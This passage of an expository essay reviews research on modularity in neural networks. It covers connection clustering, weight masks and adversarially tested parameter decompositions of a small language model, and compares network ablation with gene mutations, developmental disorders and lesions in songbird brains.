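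The retrieval results show that a linear map can largely separate content from style, or structure from meaning, in the models' activations. They do not show that the models use these subspaces, which may be unnecessary, as the best single directions for motion and colour turned out to be. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests are a natural next step, such as removing the content subspace from an image model and checking whether the model can still judge textures but can no longer recognise objects.

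## Searching the weights themselves for modules

Saha and colleagues divided up a network's activations. Dividing up its weights could describe everything the network does, because the weights are the same for every input. Researchers have grouped strongly connected neurons, searched for the weights that a single task needs, and split weight matrices into sums of simpler ones.

### Clusters of strong connections

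*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early study that its researchers have since replaced with two later papers, treats a network as a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines. Each neuron is a point, and each connection between adjacent layers is a line whose strength is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. The researchers looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They scored a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its normalised cut:

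$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections between group $i$ and the rest of the network. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, so it counts internal connections twice, once from each end. If a group's internal connections have a total strength of 30 and its outside connections have a total strength of 40, its term is 40/(60 + 40), or 0.4. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate.

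They trained small image classifiers, pruned 90% of the weights by a standard procedure, and divided each network into four groups. Having few connections could by itself lower the n-cut, so they compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Each row of the table covers ten networks.

| Training images | Networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies | Average n-cut | Average for shuffled copies |
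|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Clothing | 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Small photographs | 1 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Clothing, trained with dropout | 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |

The differences are small, though often statistically clear. With four groups, an n-cut of 1.88 means that on average 47% of a group's connection strength leads out of the group, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The researchers call the trained networks "rather monolithic".

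A cluster of strong connections also need not have a function. A strong connection from a neuron that is rarely active seldom affects the output, and two strong connections of opposite sign can cancel out. In one of the study's controls, ten networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images made of random pixels, a task with no meaningful parts for clusters to correspond to. All ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy, and their average was 1.88, the same as for the networks trained on clothing.

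### Masks on frozen weights

In the same year, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions instead. They argued that grouping neurons can hide a division of labour, because two functions may use the same neuron but different weights. They train a network on a whole task, freeze its weights, and then train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight so that the remaining weights perform one chosen part of the task.

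Training works by small adjustments, which a choice between keeping and deleting doesn't allow. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave each weight $i$ an adjustable number $l_i$ and kept the weight with probability $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. At every step the procedure draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the masked network, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

$$\text{error on the chosen part} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

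The second term, scaled by $\alpha$, pushes every $l_i$ down unless keeping the weight reduces the error. After training, the mask keeps only the weights whose probability is above 0.5. It cannot rescale weights, because that could give the network a function it never learned. Mask training also tests weights in combination, whereas the method used to find the theory-of-mind parameters scored each one separately.

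In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, depending on an extra input, and give the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers, which handle the same digits for both, than in the hidden layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. A simple feed-forward network with only its addition weights tended to add the numbers when given a multiplication problem. In the same test, an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give an invalid answer, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

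Csordás and colleagues distinguish this specialisation, in which different functions use different weights, from reuse, in which the network uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function. To test for reuse, they trained networks to calculate two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output neurons for each. A network could learn addition once and use the same weights for both sums. They gave the feed-forward network one pair of numbers at a time to make this reuse possible, but the masks for the two sums still had few weights in common.

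| | First sum correct | Second sum correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks, intact | 100% | 100% |
| Feed-forward network without the first sum's weights | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward network without the second sum's weights | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM without the first sum's weights | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM without the second sum's weights | 99% | 2% |

Chance accuracy is 1%, so the LSTM shows an almost perfect double dissociation between two instances of the same operation. Someone who didn't know the tasks might infer that the network had two different abilities. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs enter and outputs leave the network than on how similar the operations are.

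They also found weights in image classifiers whose removal greatly reduced accuracy on a single class. The resulting mistakes indicated which classes rely on similar features. How strongly this supports modularity depends on where the weights are. In the last layer of a standard classifier, each class has its own weights by design, so a drop in accuracy on one class after removing weights there would not show that earlier layers process that class separately.

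### Does a mask find a module or make one?

A network with only 1,000 weights has $2^{1000}$ possible masks, and one of them might leave a subnetwork that performs a task in a different way from the intact network. The masked feed-forward network that adds even when the input specifies multiplication is a mild example. The intact network multiplies when given that input, so the masked network's behaviour is partly a result of what the mask deleted.

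Deleting the selected weights from the intact network is a better test of whether the network uses them. The masks for the two sums pass this test, since deleting the weights each mask selects mainly harms that mask's own sum. The test is less informative for addition and multiplication, because deleting the weights selected for one operation also deletes those it shares with the other.

A further control would be to train a mask for something the network never learned, such as subtraction, or on a network with random weights. If either mask worked, mask training could construct a function, and a successful addition mask would not by itself show that the network already contained a separate adder. Csordás and colleagues report that mask training was stable in a preliminary study, but it could also be stable if it constructed the same function every time.

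### Splitting a matrix into a sum

A mask has to keep or delete a whole weight, although one weight may serve two functions at once. In the following invented example, a matrix turns two inputs into two outputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix on the right responds only to the sum of the inputs, and the second only to their difference. If one task uses the sum and another uses the difference, setting any weight on the left to zero disturbs both tasks, whereas subtracting the first matrix on the right completely removes the function that uses the sum and leaves the other intact. So in this case a component spread over all four weights is a better candidate for a mechanism than any single weight, much as a direction in activation space can be a better candidate than a single neuron.

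But the same matrix can be split into two parts in infinitely many other ways, such as into its two columns, each with zeros in place of the other. Adding up to the original weights is therefore weak evidence that the parts are real. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add three requirements. As few parts as possible should be necessary for any one input. Removing the unnecessary parts, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Each part should be simple.

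They call the parts subcomponents, and write each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Subcomponent $c$ takes its input's component along the direction $V_c$ and writes a proportional amount along the direction $U_c$, so an input at right angles to $V_c$ produces no output. In a 768 × 768 attention matrix, a subcomponent can involve all 589,824 weights but can be described by 1,536 numbers. A remainder holds whatever the sum of the subcomponents leaves out, and training keeps it small.

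### Choosing the most damaging ablation

A helper network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). Training penalises high values to keep the number of necessary subcomponents small. A second penalty applies to subcomponents that are necessary for many inputs, because these may combine two unrelated functions.

To check the estimates, Bushnaq and colleagues run the model with each subcomponent multiplied by

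$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $g_c$ is the estimated necessity and $r_c$ is any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If $g_c$ is 0, it can have any strength from nothing to full. The output should stay close to the intact model's whatever the values of $r_c$.

Training uses random values for some of these runs. For others, an optimisation procedure called an adversary searches for the values that change the output most. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the logit of a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unnecessary parts together would miss them. The adversary can remove just one, which shows that neither can be safely removed.

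This demand also rules out a decomposition with one made-up component for every training text, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. These components would work perfectly if used one at a time, but they would reveal nothing about the model. When the adversary switched on others as well, they would interfere with one another and spoil the output.

### A language model with four layers

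Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large, varied text collection. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, but not the parts that convert tokens into vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 were in use at the end. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were necessary to some degree at any one token.

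The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents active. The perplexities follow directly from the published losses. The last column gives the point in the model's own training at which it predicted text equally well.

| Active subcomponents | Loss | Perplexity | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82% |
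| Unnecessary ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only the necessary ones | 2.94 | 18.9 | 12% |

The necessary subcomponents preserve much of the model's ability, but they predict text only as well as the model did after about an eighth of its training.

The adversary does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the adversary could move the model's predictions from the intact model's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths and 25 after 160 steps. At 25, the altered model gives almost no probability to words the intact model favours, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents clearly cannot be removed.

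Complete resistance may be too strict a requirement. The small amounts of noise from many inactive mechanisms normally average out, but an adversary could remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts during evaluation. They do not know how much resistance a faithful decomposition needs.

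### One mechanism across several attention heads

Many language models have an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, that head is in the second layer, where other heads also attend to recent tokens. The decomposition yielded one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix that together produce this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. A researcher who ablated one head at a time could easily have missed that the heads share a mechanism.

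### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two main routes to this prediction. On the first, subcomponents in the first feed-forward layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries information about gender to the position of "lost". Removing the subcomponent that writes this information at that position changes the top prediction to "his". On the second route, subcomponents in the third feed-forward layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

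When they trained a mask to select subcomponents for this prediction, without an adversary, six were enough to give "her" a probability of 89.5%, higher than in the intact model. The six also produced "her" after "The lady lost". But once an adversary could set the strengths of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.05%. When they trained the mask with an adversary, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 44.3%.

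Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same weakness in much other research that uses masks to select parts of a network. The adversarial test indicates that many subcomponents besides the six also affect the answer, for example by suppressing competing words. It does not show that the six are unimportant, because the adversary's settings never occur when the intact model runs.

For "The prince lost", selection with an adversary kept 160 subcomponents. Of these, 95 were also among the 150 kept for the princess, at the same positions in the sentence. Neither set is a module for its pronoun, because the two predictions share most of their subcomponents.

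### Two ways to lose a closing bracket

The model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 54.7%. Removing two feed-forward subcomponents lowers this to 4.6% and shifts the model's predictions towards other closing marks, such as ")". The model apparently still encodes that something needs closing but has lost information about which kind of bracket it is. These two subcomponents are therefore good candidates for part of the computation specific to the kind of bracket.

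The prediction uses three subcomponents in the last attention layer. Removing two of them lowers the probability only to 49.8%, but removing the third instead essentially destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this third subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of activations, since it strongly influences many later subcomponents. If so, its role is regulatory. Researchers therefore still have to test what each unit does, even after splitting the weights into better units.

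### Would another run find the same subcomponents?

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points. They matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read, 0.48 for those they write, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Before training, the figures were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. Subcomponents from different runs are therefore much more similar than chance would produce, but they are not the same.

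The number of subcomponents in use was more stable, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one above) when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold. However, the set in use could still have differed each time. The researchers doubt that there must be one correct decomposition, because a network may have many that are equally faithful.

Evidence that a decomposition is unique would require separate runs on the same model to converge on nearly the same subcomponents, even when the penalties and the number of available subcomponents differ. If two runs disagreed, researchers could remove the subcomponents that carry gender in each and compare the effects on many texts. Matching effects would suggest that the runs had divided the same mechanism in different ways. Researchers should also search for a dissimilar decomposition that meets all the requirements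 equally well. Failing to find one would support uniqueness, but only a mathematical proof could establish it.

Earlier versions of the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, which is evidence that this kind of method can find the right answer when there is one. However, a language model may not have a single right answer.

### The cost of larger models

Earlier work had applied such methods to toy models and to parts of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a complete model, but it has only about half as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The smallest model in which Han and colleagues found separate neurons for language and reasoning is roughly 360 times as large as the decomposed model, so this decomposition cannot confirm or refute their result.

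The computation required is one obstacle to scaling up. Judging by its published dimensions, the helper network has about eight times as many parameters as the model it describes. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the model was trained on, and the search for harmful ablations added further runs at every step. The decomposition therefore probably took more computation than training the model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model only on a chosen subset of texts might take less, though it would find only the subcomponents the model uses on those texts.

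## Where the comparison with genes and brains holds and where it fails

Damage to a gene, a brain or a neural network can have a similarly narrow effect, but the three cases differ in when the damage occurs and how the rest of the system responds. These differences determine which lessons from genes and brains apply to networks.

### A gene acts through development

Ablating a weight in a trained network is more like injuring an adult's brain than like inheriting a mutation. Affected members of the KE family carry the *FOXP2* mutation from conception, in nearly all their cells, and it affects their speech only after years of brain growth and learning. A weight occupies one place in one matrix, and setting it to zero affects the network's next output immediately and leaves every other weight unchanged.

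A factor that acts through training is a closer counterpart to a gene. Candidates include the architecture, the initialisation (the weights' random starting values) and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. The activation function, for example, works in every neuron and influences what all of them learn, much as *FOXP2* works in many tissues. Like the gene, it contains no information about any particular task. To find out what such a factor does, researchers have to train some networks with it and others without it.

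A few studies have tested how a design choice affects the structure that training produces. Small GPT-2 models with a built-in attention bias learned to predict text as well as standard models, but without massive activations. Recurrent networks with tanh developed far fewer specialised units than those with softplus. Removing a super weight from a trained network, by contrast, shows only what that network depends on.

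An activation function also stays in place after training, just as many genes stay active in adults. If a researcher retrains a network with a different activation function, the result therefore combines the function's effect on learning with its effect on the finished network. To separate the two, the researcher can make the same change before training in one copy and after training in another.

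### The same damage before and after training

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, doubted the common view among psychologists that a child's inherited difficulty can be interpreted as if one part of a normal adult mind were missing. They thought that genetic disorders begin with low-level differences, such as how readily neurons fire or how they connect, and not with the loss of a mental module. They therefore represented a genetic disorder in a neural network as a change made before training, and an adult brain injury as a change made afterwards.

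Their network had 90 input units, 50 hidden units and 100 output units, and learned the past tenses of 500 invented verbs. Of these, 410 were regular and 90 were exceptions, modelled on verbs such as "hit", "hide" and "go". When undamaged, the network got all the regular verbs and all the exceptions that change a vowel right, and it applied the regular rule correctly to 77% of new verbs.

One of the three kinds of damage changed how sharply a unit responds to its total input $x$. The unit's output is

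$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/T}}$$

and a lower $T$ makes the response sharper. If $x$ is 1, the output is 0.73 when $T$ is 1 and 0.98 when $T$ is 0.25. The table gives results averaged over six networks with different starting weights. The noise figures are standard deviations, for activations that range from 0 to 1.

| Damage | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing random connections | 2.5% lowers accuracy on regular verbs to about 90% | 80% has the same effect |
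| Adding noise to the hidden units | Some ability remains at 0.7 | No learning at 0.2 |
| Sharper response ($T$ = 0.25) | Exceptions fall from 100% to 30%, regular verbs only slightly | Little effect |

Removing connections from a trained network deletes what it has stored in them. If the connections are removed before training, nothing stored is lost, and the network can learn the verbs with the connections that remain. A trained network can therefore depend heavily on connections that it could have learned to do without. Noise does more harm during training than afterwards, because a trained network can tolerate a good deal of it, while a network that learns under noise never gets a reliable example.

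The sharper response applied equally to all the hidden and output units, but it mainly harmed performance on the exceptions. Someone who saw only the scores might have inferred that a module for exceptions had failed, although the network had no such module.

Even when early and late damage harmed the same verbs most, networks that lost connections before training were worse at exceptions and better at applying the rule to new verbs than networks that lost them afterwards, at the same accuracy on regular verbs. The networks damaged before training had less capacity to learn with, so the more numerous regular verbs crowded out the exceptions.

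### Residual normality

A child's disorder can reveal a missing part of the normal adult mind only if everything else has developed as usual. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith call this assumption residual normality. They tested it in a network with two routes from input to output, one direct and one through 20 hidden units. The undamaged network came to rely more on the direct route for regular verbs and more on the indirect route for exceptions, though each route contributed to both kinds of verb.

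Damaging one route before training caused the other to take over part of its function, and overall performance became worse. After losing the whole indirect route, for example, the network learned regular verbs almost normally but had marked difficulty with exceptions. The surviving route had learned what it could of both, although the network's answers suggested an intact mechanism for the rule and a missing one for exceptions.

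They also built a version in which each route trained on only one kind of verb, so that damage to one route would leave the other to develop normally (residual normality). Early damage to the indirect route produced similar errors in both versions, so the errors could not be used to tell whether the surviving route had developed normally.

People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, have difficulty with spatial tasks, but early studies found that they scored normally on standard tests of face recognition. Some researchers concluded that their face-recognition systems had developed normally. Closer testing showed that they were better at recognising faces from a single feature than from the arrangement of several, whereas controls showed no such difference. Recordings of their brain activity also revealed an unusual response to upside-down faces. These findings suggest that the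 normal scores came from an abnormal process.

Williams syndrome also provided half of a supposed double dissociation. Researchers had reported that children with specific language impairment had particular trouble with regular past tenses, and that children with Williams syndrome had particular trouble with irregular ones. A larger study found no such particular trouble in Williams syndrome after accounting for delayed language, because all children master irregular verbs later than regular ones.

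Critics rejected the wider conclusion. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) argues that no developmental disorder provides empirical evidence of a fundamentally abnormal architecture, and that the available evidence supports residual normality. *Models of atypical development must also be models of normal development* (2003) objects that fixed-size networks are poor models of development, and recommends networks whose structure changes as they learn.

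Both objections limit what the simulations can show about children. A simulation can show that normal scores may hide abnormal development, but not how often this happens. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith themselves accept that residual normality may hold for some functions, for example when two systems are so different that neither could take over the other's function. The objections matter less for artificial networks, because the simulations show compensation in them directly, though only in very small ones.

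A narrow deficit in an adult may also have started as a broad one. Karmiloff-Smith, D'Souza and colleagues (2012) report in *Genetic and environmental vulnerabilities in children with neurodevelopmental disorders* that infants with different genetic syndromes share many difficulties, even though their outcomes may differ later. Karmiloff-Smith (2002) similarly argued in the lecture *The clue is in the genes . . . or is it?* that adult specialisation may result from development, so isolated impairments in adults may be weak evidence about the infant brain or the genes that influence it.

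Ablating a finished network avoids this complication because the remaining weights stay as training left them. Retraining a redesigned model does not, since the model may keep a capacity but perform it differently from the original. A second lesion can help reveal such a difference. In the two-route networks, removing half of one route's connections after training did more harm if the network had also been damaged before training.

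### A song that returns without practice

Living brains also change after an injury, sometimes quickly. A male zebra finch learns one courtship song and repeats it with little variation. A brain region called HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing, receives excitatory input from another region, Nif. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced Nif in five birds with a drug. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs broke down into variable, unstructured sounds like the babbling of young birds. When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five birds, the first songs, two days later, closely resembled the originals.

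The birds had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song through practice. To see what happened in the meantime, Otchy and colleagues took another group of birds and destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with successful lesions, HVC's activity dropped at once, and some songs in the next few hours were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern had recovered by the third.

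Their simulation suggests how this could happen. It represents HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons excites the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons no longer reach their firing threshold, so the chain often stops early. If each neuron then lowers its threshold until it is as active as before, the chain runs to the end again.

Otchy and colleagues call a brain region permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if the region supplies such information. A permissive region is similar to a regulatory point. Suddenly silencing either kind of region can disrupt behaviour, so the disruption doesn't show which kind it is. In rats, silencing part of the motor cortex disrupted a learned sequence of lever presses, but the sequence survives permanent damage to the same area.

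Researchers usually test a network immediately after ablation, with its weights frozen, which is like testing the bird 20 minutes after the drug. Hu and colleagues compare the finch result with self-repair, because in both cases the effect of an intervention depends partly on how other components respond. But the finches' neurons seem to have adjusted over hours and days, which a frozen network cannot do. Self-repair happens within one run and uses the model's existing weights.

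After an ablation, researchers could run the model on texts that don't exercise the lost capacity and adjust only the thresholds of the remaining neurons until each neuron's average activity matched its level in the intact model. If the capacity returned, the removed component was probably permissive. The repair of OLMo-1B after the loss of a super weight is harder to interpret, because the training gave the damaged model practice at the ability it had lost.

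Even in songbirds, recovery is not always quick. Coleman and Vu, in *Recovery of Impaired Songs Following Unilateral But Not Bilateral Lesions*, found that birds recovered when a different region was damaged on one side of the brain, but not when it was damaged on both. *Lesions in a songbird vocal circuit increase variability in song syntax* reports that after damage to another region, the order of syllables remained more variable for as long as the researchers followed the birds. Torok et al., in *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, disrupted neurons in HVC itself, and song recovered over more than 70 days, long enough for the birds to practise. A lasting deficit does not prove that a region is instructive either, because the brain may have no way to replace a permissive input.

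### Position and precision

Strokes and head injuries do not follow the boundaries between functions, so two abilities may fail together only because their tissue lies side by side. Deliberate lesions can also miss part of their target. Otchy and colleagues tried to destroy Nif with an electric current in 11 birds, but destroyed more than 80% of it in only four. To check that their drug had not reached HVC, they also injected it slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, where it had no effect on song.

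Neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layer have no physical neighbours. If a researcher swaps neuron 5 with neuron 900, along with all their weights, the layer computes the same output. If ablating one neuron harms two capacities, the reason therefore cannot be that the ablation also damaged nearby neurons. Position does matter elsewhere in a transformer, as with the order of the layers or the pairs in rotary encoding.

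A researcher can also restore the network exactly and repeat the test on the same inputs, which let Yavuz test every subset of 12 neurons. A drug can wear off, but the animal will not be in exactly the same state for the next test. Only the change itself is precise, because zeroing one neuron still alters the input to every later layer, much as silencing Nif disturbed HVC.

### One model is one individual

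Asking one model a thousand questions is like measuring one individual a thousand times. The results can give a precise estimate for that model, but they don't show whether the same training procedure would produce the same structure from different starting weights. Only repeated training can show that, which is expensive for large models.

Han and colleagues studied six models from four families instead of repeated training runs of one model. The pattern of shared neurons was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between pairs (1 would mean an identical order). The average correlation for the effects of swapping activations was 0.59. This is good evidence that the result is not peculiar to one model, but it cannot separate differences due to chance in training from those due to data, size or design.

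Language regions lie in similar places in most people's brains, so neuroscientists can look for the same region in different people. But when networks are trained separately, neuron 1,000 in one has no particular relation to neuron 1,000 in another. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the steps of a computation stayed fairly stable across training and model sizes, but the components that carried them out changed. Researchers who compare training runs should therefore ask whether similar functional sets form each time, not whether those sets contain the same numbered neurons.

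### Does separation without an energy cost point to a general principle?

Brains also use a lot of energy, roughly 20% of the body's total according to Han and colleagues. Using a small, separate set of neurons for each kind of task could save energy, so specialisation in brains might be a response to this demand. Language models are not under the same pressure, because their training does not penalise active neurons. They still develop largely separate neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. They compare this with the wings of bats and birds, since a trait that arises independently in different systems is probably a good solution to a problem they share.

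Genes, brains and neural networks may share the problem of interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to work out motives, physical evidence and logical consequences at the same time, without confusing the activity that represents each. During training, an adjustment that improves one ability may also harm another that uses the same neurons. Using separate neurons for different functions would reduce both problems.

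The conclusion about energy needs only one clear case of separation without pressure to save energy, and the separation between language and reasoning is fairly clear. But brains and models might still specialise for different reasons. Evolution might have favoured specialisation because it saves energy, while training favours it because it reduces interference.

Functions can also avoid interfering with one another by using different directions across the same neurons, as in the tanh networks. Those networks had no energy cost either, yet their units specialised much less than units in softplus networks trained on the same tasks. Whether functions separate by neuron therefore depends partly on the activation function. If there is a general principle, it more likely concerns keeping computations separable than giving each its own neurons.

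Wiring in a brain also takes up space and energy. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith describe models in which a preference for short connections leads nearby units to take on the same function. This could help explain why a brain's specialised neurons cluster in regions. Han and colleagues' result cannot be used to test that explanation, because the neurons in their models have no spatial positions.

The comparison with wings also assumes that brains and language models developed their organisation independently. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, but language models learn from text written by people whose brains already have that organisation. Han and colleagues do not consider in their main text whether models might inherit structure this way. This could happen even if the text never described the brain. People tend to put computer code, arithmetic and stories about relationships in different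 documents, with different vocabularies. A model might use separate neurons for them because the texts differ, even if the reasoning did not require it.

Existing evidence only partly settles whether networks inherit this separation from human text. GPT-2 also learned from human text but showed little separation among the kinds of reasoning, so such text is not enough by itself, although GPT-2 may have been too weak to learn the relevant structure. Networks that were never trained on text provide better evidence. Han and colleagues cite an image network that developed largely separate parts for faces and objects, and recurrent networks also formed clusters for different operations. Training can therefore produce separation without inheriting it from language. However, these networks do not show that training would produce the same boundaries between language and formal, physical and social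 reasoning without inheriting them, and the match with those boundaries is the most striking part of the comparison with brains.

An experiment with small models could test the inheritance explanation. A program would generate language tasks and all three kinds of reasoning problem using a shared vocabulary. Some models would train on documents that each contain one kind of task, and others on documents that mix all four. Each condition would be run from several starting points. Separation only in the first group would suggest that the organisation of the text was responsible, while equally strong separation in both groups would favour the tasks themselves as the explanation. Adding a penalty for active neurons to some runs would show how much pressure to save energy contributes to the separation.
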